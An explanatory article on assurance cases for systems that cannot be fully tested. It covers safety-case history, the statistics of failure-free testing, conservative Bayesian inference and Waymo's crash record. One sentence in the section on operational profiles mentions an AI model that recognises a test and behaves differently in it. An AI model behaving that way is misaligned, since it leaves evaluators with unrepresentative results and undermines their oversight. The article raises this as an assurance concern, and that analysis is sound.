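# Assurance cases for systems that cannot be fully tested

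## What an assurance case is and what evidence it joins

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Regulators ask for such arguments because they must sometimes approve a system before anyone can run the test that would settle whether it works. The test may be too dangerous or need too many repetitions, or policy may forbid it, as the moratorium on explosive nuclear tests does for weapons laboratories.

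The primary protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, could not be fully tested. It is a set of computers that monitor the reactor and shut it down when the readings turn dangerous. Nobody would permit engineers to measure its failure rate by putting the reactor in real danger several thousand times, but they can feed the computers simulated emergencies. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the final report of a study group advising the British safety authorities, gives the number of tests required. The plant's safety analysis required the system to fail no more than once in a thousand demands, a demand being an occasion on which it must act. To claim this with 99% confidence, testers need some 4,600 simulated demands in a row without a failure. For one failure in ten thousand, they need 46,000. Each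 test at Sizewell took about five minutes, so the first claim would take sixteen days of testing and the second over five months. At the same rate, a claim of one in a million would take more than forty years.

Before Sizewell B opened, a minister told Parliament that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the operation of the station's software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). This requirement leaves open what such a case may contain beyond test results and how much confidence it provides. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) ask the second question in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*.

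### From nuclear licences to oil platforms

Safety cases began in British nuclear licensing. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, every nuclear plant needs a licence, and a standard licence condition requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case (Wilkinson, *Safety Cases*, 2002). ONR, the present nuclear regulator, still works under that Act. The chemical industry followed after a series of accidents. After an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, a panel of experts proposed that operators of hazardous plants should identify their major hazards, control them and prepare to limit the damage. The 1976 chemical release at Seveso in Italy led to a similar European directive. British regulations of 1984 implemented the directive by requiring manufacturers to write a safety report on their dangerous substances, the accidents these might cause and the precautions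 in place. All of this rested on the principle that whoever creates a risk must analyse and control it, while the state sets goals and checks the analysis.

The offshore oil industry was late to adopt safety cases. On 6 July 1988, fires and explosions on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 men. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that operators should submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). The regulations came into force on 31 May 1993. *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*, in Oil & Gas Journal, reports that operators submitted 215 cases for existing installations and designs, all but one on time. *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) traces the original concept to Cullen's report, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins,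 Habli and Morgan, 2026) puts the formal introduction in 1965, which fits the licensing record better. Railways, carmakers and healthcare have since adopted the method, as have the owners of high-rise residential buildings in Britain, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has begun to sketch safety cases for AI models.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

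A claim is a statement about the system that the case is meant to support. Evidence is the material used to support the claim, such as test results, analyses and maintenance records. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. In *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, Bishop and Bloomfield (1998) also count a lower-level claim as evidence if it has its own argument. A large case therefore becomes a hierarchy, in which a conclusion about a component supports a conclusion about the plant.

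The older approach, certification against a standard, essentially specifies which evidence a developer must produce. Rushby (2015) says in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that the chief novelty of an assurance case is its explicit argument. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which Stroud reproduces, goes further and requires the argument to be sound. An argument is valid if true premises would guarantee a true conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. An assessor can check validity on paper, but nobody can be certain of a premise such as "the simulator behaves like the plant", so even a well-built case leaves some doubt.

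The invented example below shows how the parts of an assurance case fit together. It draws on the kinds of claim that Bishop and Bloomfield list. Its top claim is that a computerised shutdown system is safe enough to protect a particular reactor under that reactor's present operating rules. Five lower claims support this claim.

| Claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports the claim | What the argument assumes |
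|---|---|---|---|
| Correct function: the software orders a shutdown in every plant state for which the specification demands one | Mathematical proof that the code meets the specification | The proof covers every specified input, including those nobody has tested | The specification lists every dangerous state |
| Response time: the control rods start to drop within two seconds of a dangerous reading | Analysis of the slowest path through the program; measured timings | The slowest path takes less than two seconds | Sensors and rod mechanisms keep to their own time limits |
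| Fail-safety: after a power loss or the failure of any one channel, the reactor is shut down or still protected | Analysis of how faults spread; tests with parts disconnected | Each listed fault ends in a safe state | No single cause disables several channels together |
| Reliability: the system fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand | 4,600 simulated demands without a failure | A worse system would have at most a 1% chance of so long a clean run | Simulated demands occur in the same proportions as real ones |
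| Maintenance: staff can replace parts and change settings without undermining the other claims | Procedures, training records, repeat tests after each change | Controlled changes leave the tested behaviour intact | Staff follow the procedures |

The case makes claims about both correct function and reliability because reliability tests catch errors that the proof cannot. If the proof were flawless and the specification complete, the software could never fail on a demand, but people leave things out of specifications, and hardware wears. Bishop and Bloomfield similarly recommend supporting a single important claim with two independent arguments, so that the claim still has support if one argument is flawed. Littlewood and colleagues found this attractive but "surprisingly difficult to put on a more formal footing", because two arguments that look separate may share an assumption.

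Most of the problems are in the last column. Suppose the simulator produces mainly slow leaks of coolant, while the real plant suffers mainly sudden surges of power. The reliability claim may then be false even though all 4,600 results are accurate. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) identify this as their principal concern in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They say that a developer with claims and evidence but no sound argument connecting them has the appearance of assurance but relies on an inference that nobody has examined. Engineers therefore often draw the argument as a diagram and search it for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them.

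Writing the argument down can also improve the system. Wilkinson, a safety official, tells an anecdote about an operator who, while preparing the case for a 1970s oil platform, found long stretches of pressure-relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million on modifications. He also cautions that inspectors have found well-run installations with poor safety cases, and poor installations whose cases made them look better than they were.

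The work is expensive, particularly when it starts late. Bishop and Bloomfield report that assessing the protection software at the Darlington nuclear station in Canada took around 50 person-years, probably more than writing it, and delayed the reactor's start. The maintenance claim then proved impossible to support. Littlewood and colleagues report that the software could not be changed after commissioning, because those responsible judged it infeasible to show that a change would do no harm.

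### What tests, simulation and judgement supply

Tests run the system itself, including any faults its designers did not foresee, but they provide limited evidence about untested inputs, more so for software than for older machinery. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, but a program that handles one input correctly may fail on a nearly identical one, because changing a single digit can cause different code to run. Littlewood and colleagues give this discontinuity as the main reason computers differ from conventional equipment.

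Simulation lets engineers study conditions that nobody has tried or could safely create. They can simulate a system's surroundings, as on the Sizewell test rig, where real computers responded to signals from a simulated reactor. They can also simulate the system itself, as when they calculate how hot a reactor core would become if the rods dropped late. For reactor protection, the study group valued simulated experience above field experience because real demands are too rare for engineers to learn much from them. Simulation results depend on the model, which engineers have to validate by comparing its predictions with measurements of the real thing.

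Engineers use judgement to fill gaps in the evidence and to decide what is relevant. They judge that certain combinations of inputs cannot occur, and neither design nor test for them. The makers of the Ariane 5 rocket reused software from Ariane 4, and during launch it met conditions it had not been designed for. More testing within the old limits would not have helped. Judgement is also needed to decide how much a good record on an earlier system supports a new one (only weakly, in the study group's view) and how much a careful development process adds to reliability, for which there is no accepted measure. Where reliability data are missing, ONR asks for a demonstration worked out case by case. The more an assurance case depends on opinion, the harder it is for an assessor to resist pressure, which the study group gave as a reason for independent assessment.

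As a rule of thumb, the group preferred deterministic evidence to statistical, quantitative to qualitative and direct to indirect, but admitted that "there are always counter examples". One appears in the small case, where the proof of correct function is deterministic and would rank above the reliability tests, yet cannot show whether the specification is right. A test that includes a plant state missing from the specification might reveal the omission.

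### Failure on demand and the operational profile

A shutdown system is idle most of the time, so engineers state its reliability as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails any one time it is needed. For equipment that works continuously, such as a flight control system, they use a rate of failures per hour.

Littlewood and colleagues argue that probability applies to software, even though a program that fails on a given input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault. One source of uncertainty is which emergency will occur next at the reactor. This is aleatory uncertainty, variation from chance that remains even when the system is fully understood. Another is which of the untried inputs would trigger a fault. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which further evidence could reduce. A mistaken belief about which inputs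 are possible, as with Ariane 5, is also epistemic.

The probability of failure on demand also depends on the operational profile, that is, how often each kind of input or situation occurs in real use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shutdown system fails on one in ten thousand pump failures and on one in fifty pipe breaks. If 99% of demands are pump failures and 1% are pipe breaks, the overall probability is

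0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0003,

which comfortably meets a requirement of one in a thousand. If pipe breaks make up 10% of demands, the same sum gives about 0.002, and the system misses the requirement by a factor of two. The software is identical in both plants. A reliability figure without its operational profile is therefore incomplete, and a test programme that draws its demands from the wrong profile measures the wrong quantity.

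### A risk and the confidence in it

"The risk is one in ten thousand" describes a system, whereas "I am 95% confident that the risk is below one in ten thousand" describes what someone knows about that system. The second statement allows that the risk could be much higher.

Consider two shutdown systems, again invented. Long records have established that the old one fails on one demand in ten thousand. The new one has no record. Its assessors think it 95% likely that the design is good, in which case it fails once in 100,000 demands, and 5% likely that it hides a fault that makes it fail once in 100. They can honestly say that they are 95% confident of a risk below one in ten thousand. Yet the chance that the new system fails on its next demand is

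0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005,

about five times the figure for the old one. Had the suspected fault caused only one failure in a thousand, the sum would come to about 0.00006, which is better than the old system, and the assessors' 95% statement would read exactly the same. A confidence level alone does not reveal how bad things are in the remaining 5%.

The two systems also need different remedies. If the new system contains the fault that causes one failure in 100 demands, 500 representative tests have a 99% chance of exposing it. Only a better design, not more testing, can lower the old system's one-in-ten-thousand chance of failure.

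Sizewell B produced a dispute of this kind. The assessors of the safety case, including the regulator, agreed that the protection software met its requirement of no more than one failure in a thousand demands. They relied on the quality of the development process, analysis of the finished product and a programme of tests. Others wanted further tests that reproduced the statistical pattern of real demands, so that the failure probability could be estimated directly. Littlewood and colleagues stress that these critics wanted more confidence in the same claim, not a stronger claim. British law did not clearly settle the matter. It required operators to reduce risk until the cost became grossly disproportionate to the benefit, but left the amount of proof to the assessors' judgement. The study group could find no objective principle for deciding whether the extra tests were necessary.

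## How much testing alone can show

The 4,600 clean tests in the Sizewell B example come from a short calculation. Suppose a system fails on each demand with probability p, whatever happened on the demands before. It passes one test with probability 1 − p and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want confidence C that the failure probability is below p make n large enough that a system as bad as p would have only a 1 − C chance of a clean run:

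(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C, which gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln 0.01 about −4.6, the testers need roughly 3/p clean tests for 95% confidence and 4.6/p for 99%.

For a claim of less than one failure in ten thousand demands at 99% confidence, the formula gives

n = ln 0.01 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 46,050.

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, reports that engineers ran such a test on the Sizewell B software after the regulator had licensed it. The software originally had to meet the same figure, one in ten thousand, but the licensing evidence fell short of it. A re-examination of the plant's wider safety case then showed that a looser requirement was sufficient.

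Showing with 95% confidence that a continuously operating system has a failure rate below one per billion hours takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Civil aviation uses this target for catastrophic failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the target is not extravagant, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure.

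Testing many copies of a system at once helps less than one might hope. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for the first failure would be 114,000 years with ten copies on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

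The number of tests needed to support a claim depends much more on p than on C. Making p ten times smaller requires ten times as many tests, whereas raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more. A claim can still be supported after a failure during testing, provided that nobody then alters the system. With one failure, 95% confidence requires about 4.7/p tests instead of 3/p.

### What a clean record predicts

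The formula limits how often a bad system would pass testing, but an operator about to start a reactor wants to know how likely this particular system is to keep working. Littlewood and Strigini answer that question with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a prior belief with evidence. They assume that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate λ. To represent an observer who knows almost nothing, they initially treat every value of λ as equally plausible.

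After t hours without a failure, high values of λ have become implausible, and the observer's belief is spread over the possible rates with density t·e^(−λt). A system with rate λ survives a further s hours with probability e^(−λs). Averaging this over the observer's belief gives

∫ e^(−λs) · t·e^(−λt) dλ = t / (t + s), with λ running from zero to infinity.

If s equals t, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of running for another year. The chance of surviving a further 1% of the time already observed is 99%, but the chance of surviving ten times as long as that observed time is only 9%. This observer would need to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds on the next billion.

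Littlewood and Strigini concede that their ignorant observer is rather unrealistic, since engineers know something about a system before they test it. They also consider an assessor with definite prior beliefs who wants to show that the system has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, but can test it for only a thousand. In one of their solutions, the assessor must believe before the test that the chance is 46%, and the test raises it to 50%. Almost all the confidence comes from the prior belief, which is why researchers working on conservative Bayesian inference later studied how little an assessor can safely assume.

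### Finding and fixing faults

Developers usually test a program, repair the faults they find and test again, and the gaps between failures tend to lengthen. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to these gaps and extrapolates it to predict the reliability of the current version. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such predictions can be accurate for modest targets.

Butler and Finelli tried the method on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs at the first stage recorded and on 0.08% after five more repairs. On the curve they fitted, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter. The target was again a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in ten hours, which allows a program that handles ten inputs a second about three failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. If the curve held, the developers would reach the target after removing 23 faults. But testing can reveal a fault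 only when it causes a failure, and the 23rd would cause one about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. At normal running speed, that would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the data, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Slow systems that engineers can test quickly are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 months of testing would be enough. A flight-control computer receives about ten inputs a second, so its testers have no such advantage.

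Real projects show the same diminishing returns at much lower levels of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running, its estimated mean time to failure was 289 seconds. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, it was 1,054 seconds. Nearly twelve times the testing had produced less than a fourfold improvement. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining ones are harder to find and improve reliability less when removed. In a study of large IBM systems that Littlewood cites, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years.

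Littlewood thinks another objection is more serious because it applies at every level of reliability. The latest repair may have introduced a new fault, and the record from before the repair contains no information about it. His cautious remedy is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the tests since the repair, so the number of tests required is again 3/p or 4.6/p.

### Several versions of the same program

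Engineers guard against broken hardware by installing spares. Identical copies of a program share every fault, so the software equivalent is to have separate teams write different versions from one specification and use the majority answer.

Butler and Finelli's example shows why it is attractive to assume that versions fail independently. Suppose a system takes the majority vote of three versions, each of which fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two versions fail on the same input is about 3p², or three in a trillion. At one input a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Engineers could then test each version to a modest level and calculate the system's failure rate from the results. Without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred.

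Testing cannot establish that the versions fail independently. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so if failures were independent, coincident failures would occur about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate were once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely reveal no coincident failures, and the engineers would greatly overestimate the system's reliability.

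Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment published in 1986. They had 27 versions of a program written separately from the same requirements and ran them on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the average version failed on 0.07% of inputs. Several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

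Even when teams never communicate, their versions of a program can fail together because programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini also describe a less obvious cause, which is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on a tenth of these and on no others. Each version then fails on one input in a thousand. If these failures were independent, the chance that two given versions fail together would be one in a million. It is actually 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in ten thousand.

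Separate versions still bring some benefit. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, cite a later analysis by Hatton, who used the Knight and Leveson data to estimate that a vote among three versions is 5 to 9 times as reliable as a single version. If the versions had failed independently, at the average rate in that experiment, the vote would have been nearly 500 times as reliable. A factor of five may well justify the expense on an aircraft, but it is not enough to achieve one failure in a billion hours, and it may not apply to the next system. A vote also does not protect against an error in the specification that all the teams received.

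Littlewood and Strigini describe how the British nuclear industry designed around the limits of testing. Its guidelines never allowed engineers to assume that safety-critical software had a failure probability lower than one in ten thousand demands, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms. Sizewell B, for example, has a much simpler hard-wired system as a backup to its computers.

### Counting miles

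Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. According to the trade-press article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they calculated that it would take 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, a rate of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American average. This is the 3/p rule with a mile as the unit of testing. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

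That distance would show only that the cars were no worse than average. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, that would mean driving nearly 9 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that some purposes would require hundreds of billions of miles, and they concluded that test driving alone could not establish whether the cars were safe before they went on sale.

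In 2016 the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has reported 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with an estimate for human drivers on the same kinds of street.

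| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The claim about injuries is well supported. These rates correspond to about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. Waymo raises the human figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes thought to go unreported, but even without this correction it would be almost four times Waymo's rate. Empty cars could also distort the comparison, because they leave fewer people to be hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that nearly half of the company's recent miles in California carried no passenger. Airbag deployments depend much less on who is on board, and they show the same 82% reduction.

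An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, covered about 50 million of Waymo's miles. It found 1.28 crashes of the kind drivers normally report to the police per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own estimate. In Austin the overall crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

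Waymo's percentages imply about three serious-injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. Even the 95% upper limit for three crashes is 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate. Part of the difference may come from the cars' equipment. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human-driven car is older and often lacks automatic emergency braking. The comparison with present traffic still holds, but the objection weakens any claim that the driving software is better than an attentive person in an equally modern car.

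The record does not yet support the claim about deaths. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would have fallen just short of the required 275 million. But in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him, according to the newspaper article *Data*, which draws on federal crash reports. With one death in the record, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo drives 50 million miles a quarter. At that rate, Waymo would pass the higher requirement in the spring of 2027 if no other death counted against it. Leaving out the motorcyclist because the Waymo car apparently did not cause the crash would mean leaving similar cases out of the human death rate too.

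### Representative tests and an unchanging system

All these figures depend on two assumptions. The tests must follow the operational profile, and the system must stay the same.

Daniels and Tudor criticise the formula using examples in which past runs are a poor guide to the next. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016 and run correctly for 35,040 hours before failing on the next leap day. Another might fail after 65,535 correct runs because a counter overflows. They conclude that failure statistics for software do not deserve confidence. The examples are better evidence against careless use of the formula than against probability itself, since a test programme without a leap day or a long uninterrupted run omits part of the operational profile. But the examples also show how hard it is to know that a profile is complete. An AI model that recognises a test and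 behaves differently in it would make the test results unrepresentative even if the inputs looked right.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their earlier paper and deny that they ever set a fixed limit on what testing can show. Faster computers have made very long simulated test runs practical. The two think this shifts the doubt to whether the test equipment reproduces real use and whether the procedure that marks each answer right or wrong is reliable.

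Waymo's record has both problems. Its human benchmark excludes freeways, so the comparison can't support claims about freeway driving. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that the company filed two recalls in November 2026 covering its fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One followed eleven incidents, none causing a collision, in which cars entered or mishandled closed freeway lanes. Waymo also suspended freeway trips. The other recall concerned a crash at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. A car had stopped for an officer, then driven on when it could no longer detect him. Waymo fixed this fault by sending new software to the cars.

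The correction presumably made the cars safer, but it also made them a slightly different system from the one that had driven the earlier miles. Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that any software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate previous experience. Suppose Waymo updated its software monthly and restarted its count each time. At its present pace, each version would drive about 17 million miles. That would still be enough to show a lower injury rate, with about 11 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 63. But a month without deaths would support only a claim of fewer than 18 deaths per 100 million miles, about sixteen times the American average. To count the older miles as well, Waymo would need separate evidence that the update had not made the cars more dangerous.

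## Adding prior knowledge to a record without failures

Engineers seldom know nothing about a system when they begin to test it. They may have proved parts of the code correct, or built similar systems that ran for years without trouble. Bayes' theorem lets an assessor combine such knowledge with the test record. If the prior belief over the possible failure probabilities x has density f(x), the belief after n demands without a failure is proportional to

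f(x) · (1 − x)ⁿ.

The second factor, the chance of a clean record, reduces the weight on high failure probabilities but barely changes the weight on low ones. A system that fails once in 1,000 demands would almost never complete 10,000 demands without a failure, and one that fails once in 10,000 would do so 37% of the time. For systems that fail once in 100,000 and once in a million, the figures are 90% and 99%. The record therefore barely changes the assessor's view of how plausible these two rates are relative to each other, so when failures are this rare, much of the answer depends on the prior.

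Few assessors can defend a complete prior, and statisticians often choose a convenient curve instead. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this adds assumptions nobody has justified. The uniform prior treats every failure probability as equally plausible, which implies that the system will fail on half its demands. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, call this apparent caution deceptive, because most of the belief sits on failure probabilities so high that a few tests without failures rule them out, and confidence then rises very quickly.

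*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much more testing is needed when a prior is only partly specified. Under a uniform prior on the probability of failure per demand, 4,602 demands without a failure give a 99% chance that the next 46 will also succeed. Salako and Muhammad then kept only three facts about that prior: how much belief it places on a failure probability below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Reaching 99% under every prior that fits those facts takes about 46,900 demands without a failure, roughly ten times as many.

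### The least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference starts from a partial prior belief that an assessor can defend, typically a statement such as "I am 90% sure that this system fails on at most one demand in 100,000". In symbols, the assessor believes with probability θ that the failure probability is at most ε. Infinitely many priors fit such a statement. The method finds the one that, given the observed record, least supports the claim being assessed.

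Suppose the claim is that the failure probability is at most p, where p is larger than ε, and let a sceptic arrange the belief. The sceptic has to place a total of θ on values up to ε, and puts all of it at ε itself, where a good system is least likely to produce a clean record. The other 1 − θ has to lie above ε. Any of it between ε and p would support the claim, so the sceptic puts it just above p, where a bad system is most likely to slip through the tests. That leaves two points, and Bayes' theorem gives the odds that the claim is true:

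θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [(1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ] ≈ θ/(1 − θ) · exp(n(p − ε)).

The first factor is the odds before testing, and the second is what the tests add. Zhao and colleagues prove that no prior consistent with the assessor's belief gives a lower result.

In an invented example, θ is 0.9, ε is 0.00001 and p is 0.0001. The odds start at 9 to 1. Ten thousand failure-free demands multiply them by exp(0.9), or about 2.5, which gives 22 to 1 and raises confidence from 90% to about 96%. For 99% confidence the odds must reach 99 to 1, which is 11 times the starting odds. That takes ln 11 / 0.00009, or about 27,000 failure-free demands, compared with 46,000 under the formula for testing alone.

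The saving depends on both parts of the belief. The table gives the clean demands needed for 99% confidence in the same claim.

| Prior confidence θ | ε = 0.00001 | ε = 0.00005 | ε = 0.00009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 27,000 | 48,000 | 240,000 |
| 0.5 | 51,000 | 92,000 | 460,000 |
| 0.1 | 75,000 | 136,000 | 679,000 |

When ε is half of p, even the confident assessor needs no less testing. As ε approaches p, the good and bad systems become so alike that tests cannot separate them, and when the two values are equal, confidence stays at 90% however many tests pass without a failure. A claim stricter than ε gets no support, because the sceptic can place all of θ at ε, where the claim is false. An assessor who wants to claim one failure in a million must therefore start with a belief about failure probabilities below one in a million.

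### One figure for a wider safety case

The safety analysis of a whole plant usually needs a single failure probability for each component, not a statement of confidence. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recall how people seemed to reason at one stage of the Sizewell B discussions. People were reasonably confident that the protection software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so they would claim only one failure in 1,000 demands and treat that figure as true. The paper examines when such reasoning holds.

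The chance of failure on the next demand is the average of x over the assessor's belief. Suppose the assessor has confidence 1 − d that x is below y, leaving doubt d. Before any testing, the sceptic puts all the confidence at x = y and all the doubt at x = 1, where the system fails on every demand. The average is then y(1 − d) + d, which is never smaller than d. To claim a failure chance of one in 1,000, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence that x is below one in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues accept that this is too severe for practical use.

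Even a short record without failures greatly reduces the worst-case figure. Once the system has handled a demand correctly, it cannot be one that always fails. The sceptic must now assume a failure probability low enough to make n clean demands plausible but high enough to raise the average, and the worst choice is close to 1/n. A doubt of d then adds only about d/(2.7n) to the average. If the expert is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.0005, the worst-case figure falls from 0.0105 before testing to 0.00057 after 50 clean demands and 0.000504 after 1,000.

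Fifty demands help much more here than 10,000 did in the earlier example because the two calculations measure different things. This one measures an average, which depends mostly on a few very unreliable systems that short tests expose. The earlier one measured confidence in a bound, which depends on systems that only just miss the bound and take a very long time to detect. Each measure therefore has its own worst-case prior, and Zhao and colleagues show that using one measure's worst-case prior for another gives an answer that is too optimistic.

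Strigini (2025) applied the same mathematics to regulation in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, presented at a June workshop of IFIP, an international federation of computing societies. He supposes that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a one-in-ten-million chance of an accident per flight, and that the other 10% have a one-in-a-hundred chance. Averaged over both groups, the risk to a passenger on a new model is about one in a thousand per flight, 10,000 times the certified figure. As a model accumulates safe flights, the bound on its risk falls towards the certified figure. If nobody knows how unsafe the other 10% are, the d/(2.7n) rule implies that a model needs some 400,000 safe flights before the chance that it is one of them adds less than one in ten million to the bound.

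Strigini suggests stating "backup claims", such as "even if the main figure is wrong, the risk is at most one in 10,000". Safety analyses often contain the material for such claims, although that material would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain. In his example, a fully reliable backup claim of one in 10,000 would cut the initial risk from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000. After enough safe operation, the backup claim stops helping because the record already rules out the worst cases.

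### The chance that software has no faults

The expert in Bishop and colleagues' example can never claim a failure probability below 0.0005, however long the software runs without failing. Most engineers would find that unreasonable after millions of successful demands. One remedy is to state a second, smaller bound, but experts are poor at judging the extreme tails of a distribution. The other is to assign some probability to the software having no faults. Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable with this belief because it can be based on a simple design and a formal proof that the developers "got it completely right".

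Suppose the expert is still 99% confident that the probability of failure per demand is at most 0.0005, but this now includes 90% confidence that the software has no faults. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the worst-case failure probability is 0.000032, about one-sixteenth of the 0.000504 it would be without the confidence in fault-free software.

Strigini and Povyakalo built a method around the belief that software may have no faults. They count a defect as a fault only if it would violate a safety requirement. Software without such faults never fails dangerously, so the chance that a system gets through any period without a dangerous failure is at least the probability that its software has no faults. If a system will face 10,000 demands in its life, an operator who wants to be 90% sure that it never fails dangerously could show either a failure probability of at most one in 100,000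 per demand or a 90% chance that it has no faults. The second claim also holds under a new operational profile, provided that the range of possible demands and the correct responses to them stay the same.

To add a clean record of t demands, they again look for the worst case. If the software does have faults, let it fail with probability q. The chance of surviving s more demands is then

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(t+s)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^t].

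A failure probability q near 1 would already have caused a failure, and a q near 0 makes future failures unlikely, so the worst value lies between them. If a fleet of cars has run for a year without a failure and P, the prior probability of perfection, is 0.5, the chance of another such year is above 80% in the worst case. If P is 0.9, it is above 95%. Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer, who gave no special weight to perfection, would put the chance at only 50%.

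Confidence that software is fault-free is not enough on its own. US aviation rules require that no catastrophic failure from a piece of equipment be anticipated in the whole life of an aircraft type, and 90% confidence in fault-free software would arguably meet that requirement. But Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that anyone would accept the aircraft if the remaining 10% covered software that could fail once in every hundred flights. The developer also needs evidence that the software would rarely fail even if it did contain a fault, though this evidence can be far weaker than what would be needed to show a one-in-a-billion chance of failure.

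A single failure invalidates the argument, because the probability that the software is fault-free drops to zero and a cautious assessor has nothing else to rely on. Strigini and Povyakalo defend this fragility on the grounds that when a product with a reputation for perfection fails, its owners normally withdraw it, find the cause, and either repair the design or show that it did not cause the failure.

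### Driverless cars and their updates

Zhao and colleagues applied the two-point result to Kalra and Paddock's question about driverless cars. They used the same human death rate and supposed that a company aims to make its cars a hundred times safer than human drivers. If an assessor is 90% confident before road testing that the company has succeeded, 69 million miles without a death give 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. Testing alone requires 275 million miles. If the assessor's prior confidence is 10%, the required distance rises to 476 million miles.

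High prior confidence might come from the design of the vehicle. Nobody can yet prove a large machine-learning system correct, but a car may also carry a simple safety monitor that can bring it to a stop. If the monitor uses no machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional methods.

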